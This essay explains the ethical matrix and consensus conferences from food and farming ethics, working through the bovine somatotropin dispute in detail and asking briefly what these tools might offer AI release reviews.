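# Ethical matrices and consensus conferences from food and farming: what they show about reviewing AI releases

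## Why food and farming ethics is a comparison for AI release decisions

The ethical matrix and the consensus conference are deliberation tools, which give people a structured way to reason together about the ethics of a decision but leave the answer to them. An ethical matrix is a grid with moral principles along one side and the groups a technology affects along the other. A consensus conference is a public hearing, developed in Denmark, where a panel of citizens questions experts and writes a joint report. Both tools became known through disputes over food and farming from the late 1980s on, when governments had to decide about genetically modified crops, hormones for dairy cows and other new farm technology. People have since tried versions of both on AI.

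The case for using ethical matrices and consensus conferences to review AI releases is that releasing an AI model resembles approving a new farming technology. In 1987 the American company Monsanto asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell Posilac, a genetically engineered form of bovine somatotrophin (bST). Cows make this hormone themselves, and an extra injection every two weeks raises their milk yield by a claimed 10 to 15%, according to *The role of food ethics in food policy* (2000) by Ben Mepham, the British bioethicist who devised the ethical matrix. The FDA had to decide before anyone could know the long-term effects, and milk drinkers, rival farmers and the cows would live with the result without having chosen it. A company deciding whether to release an AI model also has incomplete evidence, because its tests cannot cover everything users will do with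 the model. Some of the harms, such as fraud, fall on people who never use it.

### What safety assessment left out

The FDA's *Bovine Somatotropin (bST)* lists what the agency must establish before it approves a drug for food-producing animals: that the milk or meat is safe to eat, that the drug does not harm the treated animals or the environment, and that it works. The agency approved Posilac, a bST drug, on those terms in November 1993. It reasoned that people digest bST like most other proteins in food, and that farmers could manage the side effects in cows under normal farming conditions. The list does not cover whether anyone needs more milk, or what happens to farmers who would rather not use the drug.

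Opponents took some of the missing questions to court. In *Stauber v. Shalala* (1995), a group of consumers argued before the United States District Court, Western District of Wisconsin, that the FDA should have required labels on the milk and studied the effects on dairy farmers. The judge dismissed every claim, holding that environmental law did not require the agency to examine social and economic effects unless those effects would themselves damage the environment. Public demand could not justify a label either, because the plaintiffs had shown no material difference between the two kinds of milk, and labeling identical milk as different would be misbranding. The judge called some of the plaintiffs' concerns valid, including their worry about how the agency decides that a risk to cows is "manageable", but let the approval stand because the legal test was whether the FDA had acted arbitrarily.

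Mepham cites a 1994 US government forecast that by 1999 farmers who adopted the hormone bST would gain $3 per cow a year, while those who declined it would lose $84. A later study of New York farms estimated the adopters' gain at $27 per cow, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mepham also reports a British survey he co-authored, in which 79% of dairy farmers and about 65% of consumers did not consider bST ethically acceptable.

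Health Canada (1999) looked at much the same evidence on cows and refused to approve bST. It had appointed two expert panels. The panel on human health found no significant risk. The refusal was based on the veterinary panel's findings that bST raised the risk of mastitis, a painful udder infection, by up to 25%, of infertility by 18% and of lameness by up to 50%. The American court record gives the extra mastitis as about 0.1 cases per cow per year, which is consistent with a 25% rise if an untreated cow has 0.4 cases a year.

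The European Union had suspended sales in 1990 and made the ban permanent from 1 January 2000. In its *Council Decision of 17 December 1999 concerning the placing on the market* (1999), the Council of the European Union based the ban on a rule that nobody may give a farm animal a substance for a non-medical purpose unless studies or experience show that it does not harm the animal's health or welfare. The only purpose of bST is to increase milk production, so any established harm to the cow was enough to rule it out. The FDA, by contrast, asked whether farmers could manage the harm. More data on mastitis would not have reconciled these positions, because the regulators disagreed on a moral question, which was how much illness in a cow is acceptable for the sake of milk.

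Scientists also disagreed about human safety. An EU scientific committee concluded in March 1999 that bST posed a potential risk to public health, as CORDIS reported in *BST-usage causes public health concern*. One worry was insulin-like growth factor 1, a hormone whose level rises in the milk of treated cows. Within a month the FDA (1999) replied that the committee's conclusions about it did not appear consistent with current science. The Council did not mention human health in its decision, so the ban did not depend on which side was right.

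The dispute over genetically modified crops and food was similar, and there is good evidence about what the public wanted to know. Marris, Wynne and colleagues held 55 focus groups in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom between 1998 and 2000 for *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2002). Participants asked why the products were needed, who would benefit, who had decided to develop them, and who would be held responsible for unforeseen harm. They did not ask for zero risk. They accepted that science could not predict every effect, but they distrusted officials who denied the uncertainty. Most of their arguments drew on how regulators and companies had behaved before, and their standard example was the BSE ("mad cow") epidemic.

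Focus groups reveal which arguments people use, but they are a poor guide to how many people hold each view. A survey from November 1999 fills part of that gap. In *Biotechnology and the European public*, Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues found widespread opposition to genetically modified food but continued support for medical uses of biotechnology. People were unwilling to accept the risks they perceived where they saw real moral difficulties or no real benefit. So the need for a product affects how much risk people will tolerate from it, and an assessor who examines only the hazards will not consider that need.

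Marris and colleagues add a warning for every ethical tool in this field. Officials tended to sort public worries into "risk", which they sent to scientists, and "ethics", which they sent to ethicists or a public consultation. The participants' questions did not fit this division. For example, whether anyone will enforce the rules on a farm is a question about both safety and whom to trust. An ethics panel that receives only what the safety reviewers have left over will probably miss much of what people object to.

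### Principles borrowed from medicine

Mepham started from medical ethics. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed that doctors and researchers test their decisions against four principles. Respect for autonomy means letting people make their own informed choices. Non-maleficence means not causing harm, and beneficence means doing good, such as curing a patient. Justice means treating people fairly.

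These are prima facie principles, meaning each holds unless a stronger moral consideration overrides it in a particular case. The idea comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who observed in *What Makes Right Actions Right* that a person usually has several such duties at once. Keeping a promise is a duty because of the kind of act it is, but another duty may outweigh it. Ross offered no formula for deciding which duty matters most. One studies the situation until one reaches a "considered opinion (it is never more)".

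Beauchamp and Childress call this step balancing, and *Compassionate Principlism* repeats their example of it. A doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the library trip is, whether they could go another time and whether a colleague could take the case. She stays if the patient is likely to die without her, but the promise still counts, which is why she looks for a way to keep it.

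By the same reasoning, both sides of the bST dispute in farming have a point. A ban restricts the farmer who wants to use the hormone, and selling the milk unlabelled restricts the shopper who wants to avoid it. Both infringe autonomy, and either would still do so if it were allowed. Mepham merged the two principles about harm and benefit into one, well-being, and applied the resulting three principles to farmers, treated animals and wildlife as well as to consumers, whose position resembles a patient's.

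Beauchamp and Childress justify choosing these principles over others by saying that they belong to the "common morality", the norms that everyone committed to morality shares, whatever their religion or profession. This claim matters more to a regulator than to a philosopher, because a regulator has to justify decisions to people with different beliefs. It would matter to an AI company with users in many countries for the same reason.

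The evidence for a common morality is mixed. Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014), in *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, asked 317 students and professionals to rate how moral 14 values relevant to medicine were, and 247 to do the same for business and finance. If the four principles of biomedical ethics were the core of a shared morality, they should have scored high in both fields. They scored lower than other values on several measures, and the field affected the ratings. Christen, Ineichen and Tanner concluded that the principles serve mainly to justify decisions. This is a real but limited difficulty for the theory, because the respondents were mostly at one Swiss university or in a network of health professionals, and someone can rate "autonomy" as a less moral-sounding word than "honesty" and still think it wrong to treat patients against their will. Childress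 and Beauchamp (2021), in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, continue to defend the common morality against critics who deny that it exists.

A grid of principles can probably be useful even if not everyone everywhere holds each principle. Its users only need to agree that each one is worth checking. Mepham thinks that consensus on a single moral doctrine is unrealistic and possibly dangerous, and he expects people to weigh the principles differently.

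### Tools that supply content and tools that supply a procedure

People can organise a moral discussion either around principles or by fixing the rules of the discussion and letting the participants decide what matters. *Description of Ethical Bio-Technology Assessment Tools for Agriculture and Food Production* (Beekman, 2004), an EU-funded project's survey of the available methods, makes this distinction between substantive and procedural tools. A substantive tool starts from set terms or propositions, which its users apply to the case. In risk-cost-benefit analysis, for example, the user gathers data under fixed headings and calculates a value for each option. A procedural tool sets a sequence of steps or rules for how people interact and leaves the content to them. In the Delphi method, for example, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read one another's answers and then revise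 their own.

A consensus conference is procedural. The citizens on its panel bring their own concerns, and no list of principles binds them. The ethical matrix is harder to place, and Beekman classes it as both, because it has fixed principles but a group can also use it to structure a meeting. (Mepham was among the authors of that chapter.)

The two approaches go wrong in different ways. Whoever writes the headings of a substantive tool has already decided part of the outcome, and a concern that fits no heading may be left out. The outcome of a procedural tool depends on who takes part. Animals cannot take part in a hearing, so their interests count only if a participant raises them, whereas a grid with a row for animals requires its users to write something there. According to the project, ethical tools are never algorithms, and their value depends on the skill of the people using them.

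### Where ethical advice can enter

A good tool can still be introduced at the wrong time. Beekman follows a genetically modified product through the European procedures in place in 2004, using a gene for cold resistance in strawberries as the example of a project idea.

| Stage | Who decides, and on what | Opening for ethical advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project idea | Researchers, often under the influence of commercial interests and national or European research agendas | A few national bodies review ethics when they set those agendas |
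| Funding | A public funder, a private one or both | Some funders ask for advice, public ones more often than private |
| Industrial development | The company, mainly on market potential | The company's own assessment, including product design |
| Field trial | Public authorities, mainly on risk to health and the environment | Public consultation; in Norway the law requires an ethical assessment |
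| Marketing approval | The same authorities, mainly on risk, with data from the trials | Public consultation; authorities sometimes ask a national ethics committee |
| Use | Farmers, retailers and consumers, in the market | Each buyer's own values |

The scheme identifies openings where advice could enter, but it is no evidence that anyone listened. It also shows a problem of timing. When a project is still an idea, the researchers can change almost anything, but they know little about its effects, and the decision to continue is largely private. By the time of marketing approval, the evidence is far better and an authority can refuse the product, but the company has already spent years on it. Monsanto was running bST trials in the early 1980s, and the FDA took six years to review its application. That is very late to raise the focus groups' question of why anyone needs the product, and American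 law did not require the FDA to ask it.

Field trials and marketing approval also have legal force, unlike the other stages. A company can ignore advice, but not an approval condition, which a product must meet before it can be sold. Countries differ on whether ethics can be an approval condition or only a comment on the application.

For AI, the nearest equivalent to marketing approval is the release review, the process by which an AI company decides whether, when and with what restrictions to make a model available. The same company builds the model, runs the review and makes the decision.

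That difference could invalidate the comparison, because ethical matrices and consensus conferences were designed mostly for public authorities with no product to sell. Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether these methods changed decision-makers' choices in food and farming, or the reasons they gave for them. The second is whether the methods could do the same inside an AI company, where the people who receive the advice also stand to gain from the release.

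## The ethical matrix: how the grid is built and filled in

Ben Mepham, a physiologist at the University of Nottingham who later took up bioethics, designed the ethical matrix for people who know a technology well but have little or no training in moral philosophy. Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues (2006) date the matrix to 1994 in *Ethical Matrix Manual*, which gives detailed instructions for using it. They expect government committees, campaign groups and companies to use the matrix to reach a decision they can defend and to record their reasons.

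### Three columns and four rows

The columns are the three principles that Mepham adapted from medical ethics: well-being, autonomy and justice, which the 2006 manual calls fairness. He combined avoiding harm and doing good under well-being, partly because three columns are simpler. He also thought that for people who look after farm animals, the duty not to hurt them is hard to separate from the duty to benefit them.

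Each column also stands for a tradition in moral philosophy. Well-being represents utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much happiness it produces. Autonomy represents Immanuel Kant's view that we should treat others as ends in themselves and not as means to our own ends. Fairness represents John Rawls's view that people must reform or abolish an unjust institution however efficient it is. Mepham admits that such short summaries come close to caricature, but drawing on several traditions can help assessors notice effects they would otherwise miss. Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, give the example of British turkeys, which breeders have changed so much that natural mating is nearly impossible and farmers rely on artificial insemination. An assessor who asks only whether the birds suffer might find nothing to report, but one who also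 has to fill in a cell about their natural behaviour would have to record the mating problem.

The rows are the interest groups. A group gets a row if it has ethical standing, meaning it deserves consideration for its own sake, and if the technology affects it differently from the other groups. Dairy farmers drink milk too, but bST affects them mainly through their work and income, so they have their own row. People disagree about whether a plant or an ecosystem has ethical standing. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix*, a guide from a British body that Mepham once directed, recommends including a broad range of groups, even those that only some people believe have standing. Users can disregard a row they agree is irrelevant, but they may never think of a group that has no row. Time limits the number of rows, because each one adds three cells to fill in, and most users keep to four.

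Mepham and colleagues offer a generic grid along these lines as a starting point:

| Respect for: | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Producers | A satisfactory income and decent working conditions | Freedom to run the business as they see fit | Fair trade laws |
| Consumers | Food that is safe and acceptable | Choice | Food they can afford |
| Treated organisms | Welfare | Freedom to behave naturally | Intrinsic value |
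| Biota (wild animals and plants) | Conservation | Biodiversity | Sustainability |

A patient's autonomy means making an informed choice, which a cow cannot do. Mepham keeps the part of the idea that applies to animals, the freedom to act according to one's own nature. A cow has autonomy in this sense if she can follow her instincts, for example by grazing and mating. A healthy, well-fed cow that spends her whole life in a shed would fare well on well-being but badly on autonomy.

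Fairness to a cow means respecting her intrinsic value, treating her as a sentient being and not just as a useful possession. That is closer to Kant's idea of an end in itself than to fair shares, so it could reasonably go under autonomy instead. The principles fit wildlife even more loosely, with autonomy becoming biodiversity and fairness becoming sustainability. A species has no choices to respect, and according to the manual, only collectives such as species or forests have ethical standing in some rows. The wording of the wildlife cells probably comes more from what people already value in nature than from the principles. These loose fits do little harm as long as users treat each cell as a prompt, but they would matter if someone compared whole columns, because the autonomy column combines food labels, grazing and the number of species.

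In the detailed version for bST, consumers' autonomy includes citizens' democratic choice about how farming should be done, as well as the choice of which milk to buy. The grid therefore has a place for the question of who decided to develop a product, which came up in the focus groups that Marris and colleagues held on genetically modified (GM) food. But it has no separate cell for the participants' first question, why anyone needs the product.

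### From a blank grid to a report

The manual describes a workshop that a government department might commission. The organisers first define the technology and the purpose of the exercise. They usually compare the present situation with the one they expect if the technology comes into use, so every later entry in the grid is a change from the present. They then choose the rows and specify the cells by replacing general words with ones that suit the case. In the bST grid, for instance, the consumers' cell "choice" became "democratic, informed choice".

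Next the organisers choose the participants. For a workshop of experts, Mepham and colleagues suggest choosing people whose views range from strongly in favour to strongly opposed. Someone has to speak for the animals and the wildlife. Well-known campaigners attract more public interest but may feel less free to change their minds. Organisers who want grass-roots opinion therefore do better to recruit volunteers with little or no public profile.

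Participants receive briefing papers beforehand, then hear and question experts with different views. Some entries in the matrix are factual, such as how much a GM crop yields, but participants still have to ask where the facts came from, since neutral observers may distrust a company's data on its own product or a pressure group's data against it. Other entries depend on values. Two people might agree on how many organic farmers a GM crop would put out of business but disagree about whether the national economic gain justifies those losses.

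The group then works through the cells, trying to see the technology from each interest group's position. This can be an open discussion, or participants can write answers in a workbook of prepared questions. Participants in past workshops praised the grid for bringing out issues they might otherwise have ignored. They also complained that it gave equal time to subjects of unequal importance and that it was hard to discuss any of them in depth. Six hours of discussion does leave only half an hour for each cell of a twelve-cell grid, including any time spent with the experts.

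Many users also score the cells. A participant gives −2 if the technology strongly infringes the principle for the affected group, −1 if it infringes it, 0 if it makes no significant difference, +1 if it respects it, and +2 if it strongly respects it. Participants can also answer "don't know". For a GM crop that tolerates weedkiller, the manual suggests +1 for farmers' profits and −1 for biodiversity. Some users prefer a scale from −5 to +5, and others record only a plus or a minus, or no score at all. The scores are shorthand, and the manual calls adding them up a serious misuse. Even within one cell, a gain and a loss of the same size need not cancel out, because many people think the duty not to harm a cow is stronger than the duty to improve her life.

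Weighing is a separate step, in which participants judge how much each cell matters. Some groups do it before they look at any effects, for example by agreeing that animal welfare is "very important", while others wait until the end. The manual allows either. Weighing first makes it harder for participants to adjust a cell's importance to suit the answer they want, but they have to weigh "animal welfare" without knowing whether the harm is a sore patch of skin or months of lameness.

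Each participant then gives an overall judgement of the technology, with all the scores in mind. The manual's sample form has boxes for qualified approval, qualified rejection, firm rejection and "don't know". It has no box for firm approval, which looks like an oversight, so anyone copying the form should add one.

Afterwards the organisers transcribe the discussion and identify where people agreed and disagreed. They send the transcript and a draft report to the participants, who can check how the organisers have used their comments. The final report goes to the participants, the relevant interest groups and whoever commissioned the work.

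All this takes about four months. The organisers start choosing participants and speakers three months before the workshop, send invitations a month later and post the briefing papers five weeks before the event. The workshop lasts one or two days. A draft report follows two weeks later and the final report about a month after the workshop. Mepham and colleagues give the example of a one-day workshop with 15 participants, which needs a project manager, a secretary, a room and recording equipment. Travel expenses make up a substantial part of the budget, but the example includes no sums.

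### Who decides what the cells say

In the organiser-led version, which the manual calls "top-down", people with experience in bioethics fill in the cells before the workshop. Participants can interpret the wording in their own way and add comments, but the structure is fixed. In the participant-led or "bottom-up" version, participants first discuss what each principle should mean for each interest group and try to agree. *Genetically modified animals for food production* describes a bottom-up workshop on GM salmon in which participants worded the principles themselves.

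The organiser-led version is quicker and keeps the discussion on the subject, but it can be undemocratic, or look it, and an organiser could abuse it. The participant-led version can reveal concerns the organisers had not thought of, but it needs a much longer opening discussion, and people who misunderstand the purpose of the grid may use it to justify a view they already held. If the organiser has a stake in the outcome, the participant-led version is probably safer, because participants may never discuss a concern that the organiser leaves out of the cells.

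Participants can also stray far from the philosophy behind the columns. In *Assessing Fisheries*, Kaiser and Forsberg used a grid with groups from the Norwegian fishing industry and found a tension between letting people take part on their own terms and keeping the insights of ethical theory. They thought the best protection against the pitfalls was to understand the social and political setting well, so a lot depends on the organisers' skill.

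### The bST grid, cell by cell

Mepham filled in the grid for bST in 2000. He marked each piece of evidence R if it suggested respect for a principle and I if it suggested an infringement, but gave no scores. The claimed rise in milk yield appears in the grid only through its effects on farm incomes, milk prices, the cows and the land.

**Cows.** For the cows' well-being, Mepham relied on a 1999 European Commission report he had co-authored. In the studies it reviewed, clinical mastitis increased by 15 to 79%. In some studies, the share of inseminated cows that became pregnant fell from 90 to 63% among cows that had calved once, and from 82 to 73% among those that had calved more often. In the largest study, the number of older cows with foot disorders more than doubled, and at least 4% of treated cows reacted severely at the injection site. Mepham also recorded two possible benefits. A farmer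 who needs fewer cows may have more time for each one, and a farmer who uses bST to prolong milking can let a cow calve less often, although few farmers did this.

Some researchers replied that it is wrong to blame bST, because cows with high yields get more mastitis however the farmer raises the yield. This would matter if farmers without bST bred their cows for higher yields instead, because a ban would then prevent less illness than it seems to. The objection fails if the comparison is between the same herd with and without the injections, and it does not explain the reactions at the injection site.

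Later evidence has not settled the matter. Dohoo, DesCoteaux and colleagues (2003) published the work of the veterinary panel that had advised Health Canada as *A meta-analysis review of the effects of recombinant bovine somatotropin*, which combined the results of randomised trials. Their estimate for mastitis is close to Health Canada's, but their estimates for failure to conceive (an increase in risk of about 40%) and lameness (about 55%) are larger. A more recent analysis of 26 studies, which covered only the product available to American farmers when used as its label directs, found no increase in mastitis or lameness. A group filling in this cell today would have to decide which analysis to trust.

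The cows' other two cells depend partly on the first. A lame cow moves about less, which restricts her behavioural freedom. Treated cows also need more concentrated feed, and that favours keeping them indoors, where they cannot graze. On intrinsic value, Mepham records the view that altering a cow's body to get more milk treats her as a mere instrument. Others, according to the manual, see bST as consistent with accepted ways of treating farm animals, and no measurement could settle the disagreement.

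**Farmers.** The US government forecast that farmers who used bST would gain a little and those who did not would lose much more. This forecast belongs under the farmers' well-being. Their autonomy cell has entries on both sides, because American farmers are free to use the hormone, European farmers are not, and some Americans may have adopted it only to keep up with competitors. Mepham supports the last point with his survey of British dairy farmers, most of whom did not consider bST ethically acceptable. This is weak evidence about Americans, since nobody could sell bST in Britain.

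Under fairness, supporters claimed that bST suits small farms as well as large ones, because the farmer injects one cow at a time. But some cows hardly respond, and the others need good feed and veterinary care. Farmers with large herds can absorb the losses from failed treatments more easily than those with small herds. Farmers in poorer countries might lose sales to competitors who can afford bST and the feed and care it requires.

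**Consumers.** Under well-being, Mepham contrasts two official reports. A joint committee of the UN's food and health agencies found no appreciable risk, partly because the gut breaks down insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), the hormone whose level rises in treated cows' milk. The later European report found clear evidence that IGF-1 reaches the gut in an active form, but could not determine how much of it would do harm. Mepham also raises a less direct danger, that some people might get too little calcium, because surveys suggested that Europeans would drink less milk if bST became legal.

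He also puts the survey of consumers here, because the cell covers acceptability as well as safety. So answers to the same question from one research project appear under autonomy for farmers and under well-being for consumers. Both placements are defensible, but they show how much judgement goes into filling in a grid before anyone weighs the entries.

Consumers' autonomy depends mostly on labels. In the United States, milk from treated cows carried no label. The FDA's *Interim Guidance on the Voluntary Labeling of Milk and Milk Products* (1994) allowed companies to say that their milk came from untreated cows if the statement was truthful and not misleading. They could not call it "bST-free", because all milk contains some natural bST. Mepham writes that such a label must also state that the FDA has found no significant difference between the two kinds of milk. The FDA had only suggested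 such a statement, as one of several ways to avoid implying that the milk was safer or better, and its guidance was not binding. Mepham's source was a report about a legal settlement in Illinois, which may explain the stricter wording. Either way, shoppers could avoid milk from treated cows only if a dairy was willing to pay for separate labels. The consumers' last cell, affordability, is neutral, because Mepham found no clear evidence that bST had changed the price of milk.

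Mepham treats the three wildlife cells together, since most of the entries are predictions. If each cow gives more milk, farmers need fewer cows, which means less manure and methane and perhaps some spare land. But if bST encourages larger indoor herds, it could increase local pollution from slurry and turn pasture into fields of a single feed crop. *The Impacts of Climate Change Mitigation Strategies on Animal Welfare* later reported that bST cuts manure by 6.8% and methane by 7.3% per unit of milk. Each treated cow eats more and excretes more nitrogen in total, however, so the environmental benefit depends on farmers keeping fewer cows.

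### One grid, two verdicts

From these entries Mepham builds one case for allowing bST and another for banning it, and the manual attributes them to the United States and the European Union:

| Interest group | Case for a licence | Case for a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers | They should be free to innovate, and users gain income | Some would have to use it against their wishes |
| Consumers | The milk is safe, so it needs no label, and prices may fall | IGF-1 may be a risk, and unlabelled milk removes choice |
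| Cows | The extra illness is minor or treatable | They suffer substantially more pain and disease |
| Wildlife | Fewer cows would produce less methane | More intensive farms would cause more local pollution |

Better data could settle some of these disagreements, such as the one about IGF-1. The two sides disagreed less about the facts on cows than the table suggests. The FDA had concluded that bST increased the risk of mastitis, and it approved a label that warns of this. It still considered the drug safe for cows, and it regards a follow-up study of more than 1,000 cows in 28 herds as confirmation. The FDA already knew about the mastitis risk, but having to fill in a row for cows might have led it to explain why more milk was worth the extra illness.

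The two sides also disagree about what counts as an ethical issue. Supporters of a licence treat job losses in dairying as a normal feature of a market economy, and they count the profits of the companies that make bST, even though the grid has no row for those companies.

Neither government used the matrix. The FDA approved bST in November 1993, the year before the matrix was introduced, according to the manual. The Council of the European Union did not mention the matrix in its 1999 ban. Mepham and colleagues say that neither government expressed its decision in ethical terms, and the two cases in the table reconstruct how each side would defend its decision if asked. The Council let companies keep producing bST in the EU for export, which fits the reconstruction badly because it is hard to reconcile with a belief that cows have intrinsic value wherever they live.

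In *Ethical priorities for future agrifood research*, Mepham writes that a research project he began in 1997, which included workshops with the matrix, "arguably" provided crucial evidence for the ban. The project also included surveys and desk research, and the Council cited the welfare report he had co-written, so his evidence may well have influenced the decision. But he would have had that influence as an expert on dairy cows, and it does not show that anyone in Brussels reasoned with the matrix.

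### How the layout changes with the case

The manual encourages users to redesign the grid, and its other examples differ a good deal from the one for bST:

| Case | Rows | Columns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning polluted land with microbes and plants (UK) | Users; affected citizens; technology providers; environment | Well-being; autonomy; justice |
| Future of Norwegian fisheries | Fishermen; fishing industry; other users of the sea and coast; society as a whole; consumers; future generations; biosphere | Well-being; dignity; justice |
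| GM salmon (Norway) | Fish producers; consumers; treated fish; environment | Increase of benefits; reduction of harm; dignity; fairness |

The British grid has a row for the companies behind the technology, with cells for commercial viability and the ability to innovate, so participants can weigh the companies' interests openly against the others. Participants also went beyond the cells to discuss whether there was a clear need for GM organisms and who would be liable if a cleaned-up site caused trouble years later.

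In the fisheries grid, the changes came from discussions with fishermen, consumers and other groups. Replacing autonomy with dignity changed what the cells covered. For fishermen, the cell includes respect for their occupation as well as control over their work. For the fishing industry, it means a voice in negotiations. Future generations cannot choose anything yet, so their cell covers knowing that earlier generations acted with respect for their welfare. The fish have no row of their own, and their pain comes under the well-being of the biosphere. The grid has seven rows and 21 cells, nearly twice as many cells as the bST grid. The organisers held a two-day workshop.

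Lay people worked out the contents of the salmon grid, which was for fish that researchers had modified to grow faster. The grid splits well-being back into doing good and avoiding harm, as in medical ethics, so that participants could compare the risks with the benefits. In the completed version, fish producers get a quicker harvest, while the treated fish get "no benefit" in one cell and possible deformities and weaker resistance to disease in the next. A single well-being column would have given the fish one negative entry, and a reader could have missed that the fish gained nothing.

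Many entries in the salmon grid end in question marks, an honest way to record what nobody knew. The entry for the treated fish's dignity, defined in the grid as freedom of movement, has no question mark. It reads "unchanged" because the treated fish were compared with ordinary farmed salmon, which already live in cages.

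## Why a completed grid gives no verdict

The bST grid can support either a licence or a ban because an ethical matrix lists moral considerations but gives no rule for weighing them against each other. If a hormone raises farmers' incomes and makes cows ill, the completed grid contains both facts, and someone still has to judge whether the income is worth the illness. Mepham and his critics agree on this, but they disagree about how much it matters and about who or what should supply that judgement.

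### Good at finding facts, weak at weighing them

Schroeder and Palmer compare the matrix with the philosopher Kurt Baier's account of moral reasoning, in which a person surveys the relevant facts, weighs them and then decides. They think the matrix is excellent for the first step, because people can't weigh an effect they haven't considered, and a row for animals prompts them to consider effects on animals. They find it no help in weighing the facts.

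Their example uses four effects of bST: illness in cows, gains for willing farmers, losses for unwilling ones, and pressure on them to use it anyway. The crudest way to weigh these effects is to count them, and three bad effects against one good one would mean rejecting bST. But counting would also let two trivial benefits outweigh one terrible harm. It also favours people who judge actions by their total results, while the matrix is supposed to leave room for Kantians too, who think some acts are wrong whatever the total.

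Another possibility is to rank the cells in advance, for example by putting human autonomy above human well-being, and human well-being above animal welfare. Schroeder and Palmer doubt that people could agree on a ranking, and any ranking would again favour one moral tradition. They conclude that the only workable option is for the affected groups to discuss the facts and, if necessary, take a majority vote.

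A vote would at least produce a decision. But voting also relies on counting, in this case counting people, so the result depends on who takes part. Schroeder and Palmer acknowledge that animals and children cannot take part in such a discussion, and leave open how to include them.

They also propose two changes to the grid. The first is a permanent row for future generations. They think the compulsory rows should be for groups that cannot represent themselves, which include people who do not exist yet as well as animals and the environment.

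The second change would replace justice with solidarity, a fellow feeling that moves people to make sacrifices for others. Schroeder and Palmer find justice ambiguous, because some people think it requires equal shares and others think it rewards effort. They imagine a starving man whose neighbour has food but will not share it. The neighbour clearly lacks solidarity, but he may not be unjust, because the starving man may once have stolen food from him out of laziness. A solidarity column would make users ask what they owe others, as well as what others can claim from them.

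The case for the extra row is stronger than the case for the new column. Schroeder and Palmer argue that little would be lost by dropping justice, because respect for autonomy already implies most of its demands. Nobody can act freely without food, for instance, so respecting autonomy means making food affordable. But the same reasoning would make the well-being column redundant. Solidarity is also ambiguous, since people often feel it only towards their own group, and Schroeder and Palmer can only hope that users will extend it to animals and the environment. Neither change helps with weighing, and the extra row gives users more to weigh.

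### Why adding up the scores does not work

Mepham and colleagues warn against adding up the scores because a point in one cell may matter more than a point in another. Suppose a technology scores +1 for farmers, −1 for consumers and −2 for cows, with one cell for each group. The total is −2 if every point counts equally, but +1 if a point for farmers counts four times as much as a point for either of the other groups.

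| Weights | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farmers 4, consumers 1, cows 1 | 4 − 1 − 2 | +1 |
| Farmers 1, consumers 1, cows 2 | 1 − 1 − 4 | −4 |
| All equal | 1 − 1 − 2 | −2 |
| All equal, with farmers split into four rows | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 2 | +1 |

Two people who agree about every effect can still get opposite totals, positive for the one who cares most about farmers and negative for the one who cares most about cows. The total is positive only if the weight on farmers is greater than the weight on consumers plus twice the weight on cows, and the entries in the grid don't determine those weights.

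Leaving the weights out does not help, because that amounts to making them equal. It also lets the organisers change the result by redrawing the rows. Large farms, small farms, organic farms and hired workers could each reasonably have a row. If all four scored +1, the total would rise from −2 to +1 without anyone learning anything new about the technology.

The totals also depend on the scale, and nobody has established that a strong infringement (−2) is twice as bad as an ordinary one (−1). If it is four times as bad, the cows' score should be −4, and the first total in the table falls from +1 to −1.

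Even a total that everyone accepted would only compare the technology with one alternative, usually the present situation. Mepham and colleagues point out that both might be unacceptable next to a third option that nobody examined. For example, a new cage for hens might be better than the old one but still a poor choice if the farmer could keep the hens outdoors.

At one point, the manual itself tells participants to "attribute a weight" to each impact when the correct word is "score."

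### Who should do the weighing

Mepham leaves the weighing to people he calls "competent moral judges", a phrase he takes from Rawls. These judges have normal intelligence and a reasonable knowledge of the world, can see both sides of a question while allowing for personal bias, and can imagine other people's difficulties. They must also look carefully into the facts and have no stake in the outcome. Mepham writes that the procedure would be made a mockery if people with commercial or ideological interests could exploit it for their own ends.

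He also wants a committee of these judges to be representative, and admits that selecting one is very difficult. Part of the difficulty is that the requirements conflict. A committee that represents the affected groups will include dairy farmers, who have a stake, but if everyone with a stake is excluded, the members will have to imagine what dairy farming is like.

Competent judges would still disagree. Mepham gives the example of an animal rights supporter and a utilitarian who agree exactly on how much a technology harms animals. The first rejects any exploitation of animals, while the second accepts a minor harm for a large human benefit. Mepham therefore expects a committee to produce several ethical evaluations and then settle on a compromise that respects them all without fully carrying out each one. Besides allowing or banning a technology, governments can restrict it, require labels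 or reduce its side effects. Compromise works better for some cells than for others, since a label on milk, for example, helps the shopper but not the cow.

Mepham makes a more modest claim for the matrix itself, that its main purpose is to make the ethical side of a public decision transparent. According to the manual, someone who cared about only one cell, such as farmers' profits, would have to reveal that. This is a good defence of the grid as a record of what a committee considered, but a weaker defence of the final judgement, because Mepham also compares assessors to jurors, who ultimately rely on a conviction they cannot fully put into words. A reader of the report could see every effect the committee discussed and still not know why it decided as it did. On the manual's sample form, participants are asked only for an overall judgement and any qualifications to it. Asking each of them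 to name the decisive cells and give reasons would probably help.

In 2007 Matthias Kaiser and others who co-wrote the manual coined the term "ethical soundness" to evaluate tools like the matrix more systematically. Three requirements that Kaiser's group had published in 2004 suggest what they were looking for. According to *Ethical Tools*, by the British researcher Matthew Cotton (2014), a tool must have ample ethical content, give good opportunities for transparent decision-making, and supply a range of viewpoints, relevant information and arguments. Cotton thinks the matrix meets all three. But a tool could meet them all without helping people weigh the arguments it brings out and choose between them.

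Users' comments fit this pattern. In the British study of cleaning polluted land, more than 85% of focus group participants felt the matrix had helped their discussion, and the rest were neutral. Schroeder and Palmer quote five favourable comments that Mepham had selected from other exercises. Four are about raising and discussing issues, and only one says the matrix helps with decisions.

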